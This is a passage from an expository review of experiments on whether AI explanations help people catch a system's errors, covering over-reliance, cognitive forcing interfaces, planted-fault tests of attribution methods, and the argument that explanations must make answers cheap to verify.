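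In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 participants to work out a model's output for a given input, and then its output after a small change to that input. Participants made more mistakes when the calculation involved more operations. But someone can pass such a test and still miss an error. For example, a parent who knows how a junk-mail filter scores messages can predict that it will reject a letter from their child's school. To see that this is a mistake, the parent also has to know that the letter is genuine.

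According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, some researchers use "debugging" to mean finding the cause of an error, while others insist that it includes the repair. A paper can therefore report successful debugging even if nobody fixed anything.

The third outcome needs two numbers because a person who rejects everything will catch every error. Some experiments also ask for a decision before and after people see the advice, which shows who changed their mind. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, use two ratios of this kind:

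- Of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

An explanation that only makes people more trusting will raise the first ratio and lower the second.

### More accurate, but with fewer errors caught

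Suppose a system gives the right answer in 80 of 100 cases, and people can accept each answer or replace it with their own. Assume that their replacements for wrong answers are always right and their replacements for right answers are always wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 | 78 |
| Right answers replaced | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 | 16 |
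| Wrong answers replaced | 8 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 8 = 80 | 78 + 4 = 82 |

With explanations, people catch only four of the system's 20 errors, compared with eight before. They accept more of its answers, both right and wrong, without getting better at telling them apart. Accuracy still rises from 80% to 82%, so the explanations would look successful in a study that measured only accuracy.

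Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With the explanations, people make six fewer needless replacements but accept four more wrong answers. If accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as replacing a right one, people are better off without the explanations. In screening for a serious disease, a missed case may well be that much worse than a false alarm.

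Whether explanations help also depends on how accurate the system is. Without explanations, people accept 90% of the system's right answers and catch 40% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 97.5% and catch 20%. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right in only 60 of 100 cases, explanations would lower their accuracy from 70% to 66.5%. Explanations would lower accuracy for any system that was right less than about 73% of the time. A company that tested them only on the cases its system handles best would miss this effect.

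### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

Recent experiments with language models found a similar pattern. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. People relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether those answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or the explanation contradicted itself. Contradictions are a useful warning, but a newer model that writes more consistently will produce fewer of them, even if some of its answers are still wrong.

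In an earlier study by Si and colleagues, people checked factual claims using either a language model's explanations or a search engine. Those using the explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Asking the model to argue both for and against each claim reduced this problem, but it did not make people significantly more accurate than those using the search engine.

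*Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, an online experiment in which 200 people sorted items by price with an AI's help, suggests that explanations can both reduce and increase over-reliance on the AI. The explanations directly reduced over-reliance. They also made people trust the AI's competence more and feel that it was responsible for the outcome, and both of these changes were linked to more over-reliance. The researchers controlled who saw explanations but only measured trust and feelings of responsibility, so the evidence that these caused over-reliance is weaker.

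Earlier experiments often could not have detected much benefit from human judgement, because the AI was better than the people. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight tasks from earlier studies, and in all of them the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In the test of the surgical system that predicted low blood oxygen, the anaesthesiologists' AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.78 with the system's help, but the model alone scored 0.81.

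Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

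On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. Together they reached 89% when people saw the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw the words that supported its answer. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

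The logic questions show how this can happen. One of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every answer option, including the wrong ones, so when the AI chose a wrong option, participants read a competent case for it. The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book, people who saw its reasons did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews by themselves, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that this taught them to rely on the AI less.

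They also tried to make people more cautious when the AI was unsure. One version of the interface highlighted evidence for both answers in those cases, and only for the chosen answer when the AI was confident. People agreed less often with the unsure answers, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. For each kind of review, the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 it was least confident about, so extra suspicion could do as much harm as good.

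Participants liked this version, especially when a person had picked the highlighted phrases. Although 70% of those judging beer reviews rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, their decisions were no more accurate.

### Making people think first

A second proposed cause is that studying each explanation takes effort, so people instead form a general view of how good the system is and follow or ignore its advice accordingly. If the system is usually right, accepting all its advice is quick and works well most of the time.

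*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether an interface could interrupt this habit. The analysis covered 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the food highest in carbohydrates and chose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, listed the foods it had recognised, and showed how much each replacement would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar the flavours were. In a quarter of the cases, it failed to recognise the food with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

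Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others were given one of three "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept advice. They had to decide by themselves first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. Another group had no AI.

| Share of answers that picked the right food to replace | All meals | Meals on which the AI was wrong |
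|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing people to think raised the share of right answers from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI still got 49% right. Over all meals, forcing people to think made no significant difference, so a study that reported only the overall result would have missed the effect.

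The experiment had no group that saw suggestions without explanations, so it shows that explanations did not prevent over-reliance, but not whether they increased it. On the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing helped significantly when the AI was wrong, but only among people who said they enjoyed demanding mental work.

Ratings were again a poor guide to performance. Participants who trusted the AI more and wanted to use it frequently tended to do worse on the meals it got wrong. Participants also found the forcing interfaces more complex.

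### Too much information

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether a model simple enough to show in full avoids these problems. About 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model that multiplied each fact about an apartment by a fixed amount and added up the results. The researchers varied whether the model used two facts or eight, and whether people could see the calculation or only the predicted price.

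The people who saw the calculation with two facts were the best at predicting the model's prices, but they did not follow those prices more closely. People who could see the calculation were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes. For example, the model priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high because it added the usual amount for each bathroom. People who saw only the price were more likely to give an estimate far from it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers on the screen overloaded people and distracted them from how odd the apartment was.

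Persuasion and unfaithful explanations don't easily explain this result, since the calculation shown was exactly what the model did. The result also clearly separates two of the outcomes, because the same display helped people predict the model but made it harder for them to notice when it was wrong.

### Tests with planted faults

Feature attributions for neural networks may also fail to show a fault at all. Researchers can test for this by planting a fault on purpose, as Ross and colleagues did with grey squares. Adebayo and colleagues did this systematically in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), with faults in the training data, the network and the images they gave it after training.

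The results depended on the fault:

- When a network had learned to recognise objects by their backgrounds, the attributions revealed it.
- When some of the training images had the wrong labels, the attributions did not reliably identify them.
- When the researchers replaced the upper layers of a trained network with random numbers, some methods went on producing much the same pictures as before.
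- When a network received images of a kind it had not been trained on, its attributions could look similar to those of a network trained on such images.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked people to judge whether image classifiers, some of them faulty, were good enough to sell. They mostly failed to identify the faulty ones from the attributions. Instead, they relied on whether the classifiers' labels looked right, which they could have done without any explanation. Heat maps also did little to protect clinicians from biased models.

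The success with backgrounds is less encouraging than it looks because the researchers knew what to look for. In a 2022 follow-up study, Adebayo and other colleagues tested explanations assuming the user did not know which irrelevant signal the network had learned. Under that condition the methods were ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Attributions also sometimes indicated that a network relied on an irrelevant signal when it did not, which could lead someone to try to fix a fault that does not exist.

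When researchers plant a fault in a system, they know the right answer to the test, which they don't with real faults. But they can only plant faults they have thought of. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from current tests may not hold in practice, and proposes a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models for comparing methods.

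### Is the answer cheap to check?

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the beer-review study, later offered a more general account of these failures in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation helps a person and an AI together make better decisions than either would alone only if it lets the person verify the AI's answer. A report of what influenced the AI usually doesn't do this, even if it is faithful.

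The argument is partly about time. Suppose a bookkeeper's software suggests a category for each payment and gets one in five wrong, and each mistake takes 10 minutes to fix later. Checking a payment then saves an average of two minutes of later work. If checking means working out the category from scratch, which takes three minutes, it makes sense to accept every suggestion. If the software quotes the invoice line that settles the question, and reading it takes 30 seconds, it makes sense to check them all.

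Five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) fit this argument. An AI suggested the right exit from a maze to 731 people, and its explanation could be a highlighted path, which they could follow to see whether it ran through a wall. Explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, where following the path was much quicker than solving the maze unaided, but made no difference in easy ones. Explanations that were harder to check worked less well, and people relied less on wrong suggestions when they could earn more for right answers. The sources in the language-model experiment also fit the argument, since a reader can open a source and look for the claim.

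The argument also accounts for many of the failures. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people had to decide whether the writer of a hotel review had really stayed there. The display could mark "hotel", "I" and "the" as signs of a fake. Those words may have influenced the model, but a reader can't use them to check whether the writer stayed at the hotel. The beer reviews took about 17 seconds each to read and judge, so highlighting words could save little effort.

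The meal task fits this pattern less well. Participants should have been able to compare the AI's list of foods with the picture quickly and see that one was missing. Yet those who were shown the list from the start picked the right food in only 8% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Making an answer easy to check is not enough if people have no reason to suspect it and the interface does not prompt them to look.

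Some explanations are useful even though they don't verify answers. The graph that revealed the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma showed a bad reason behind predictions that matched what had happened to asthmatic patients. Fok and Weld's argument is therefore a good guide for an interface that supports one decision at a time, but it is little help in inspecting a model before anyone uses it.

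### Debugging as training

If people accept explanations too readily, practice at finding mistakes in them might help. In a study by He and colleagues, 234 people tested this idea using the hotel reviews. Everyone judged ten reviews, first alone and then with a model's advice and ten words highlighted by LIME. The advice was right for eight of the ten reviews. Most participants then trained on eight more reviews, correcting the highlights and saying whether the advice was right. After each review, they learned whether the advice had been correct and which highlights they had missed. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback. Everyone then judged ten new reviews.

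Accuracy fell significantly among people who had the training, from 67% to 63%. They switched to the model's right answers in 30% of the relevant cases, down from 38%, and kept their own right answers in 61%, down from 64%, though neither change was clearly significant. The model was right 80% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all its advice.

He and colleagues suspect that seeing the model's weaknesses discouraged people from relying on it, much as early mistakes did with the cooking videos. Participants already underestimated its accuracy, estimating after the first ten reviews that it had been right about six times. The training can only have reinforced this, because the advice was wrong for half of the training reviews but only a fifth of the others. However, the changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the trained groups and the control group.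 Tiredness may explain part of the decline, as the study took 51 minutes on average.

Another possible problem is that participants learned from the feedback what the highlights should have been, rather than when the model tended to fail. The researchers had corrected the highlights by hand to match written guidelines on spotting fake reviews. EluciDebug's users, who worked on the model itself, did come to understand it better.

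*Knowing (not) to know* reports a better result from a different kind of preparation. In two experiments, people with expertise in a prediction task could do each case themselves or hand it over to an AI. Those who first received explanations of the AI's overall logic had confidence that matched their ability more closely, which should help them decide which cases to hand over. Unlike the debugging exercise, which mainly showed people the model's limits, these explanations taught people something about their own.
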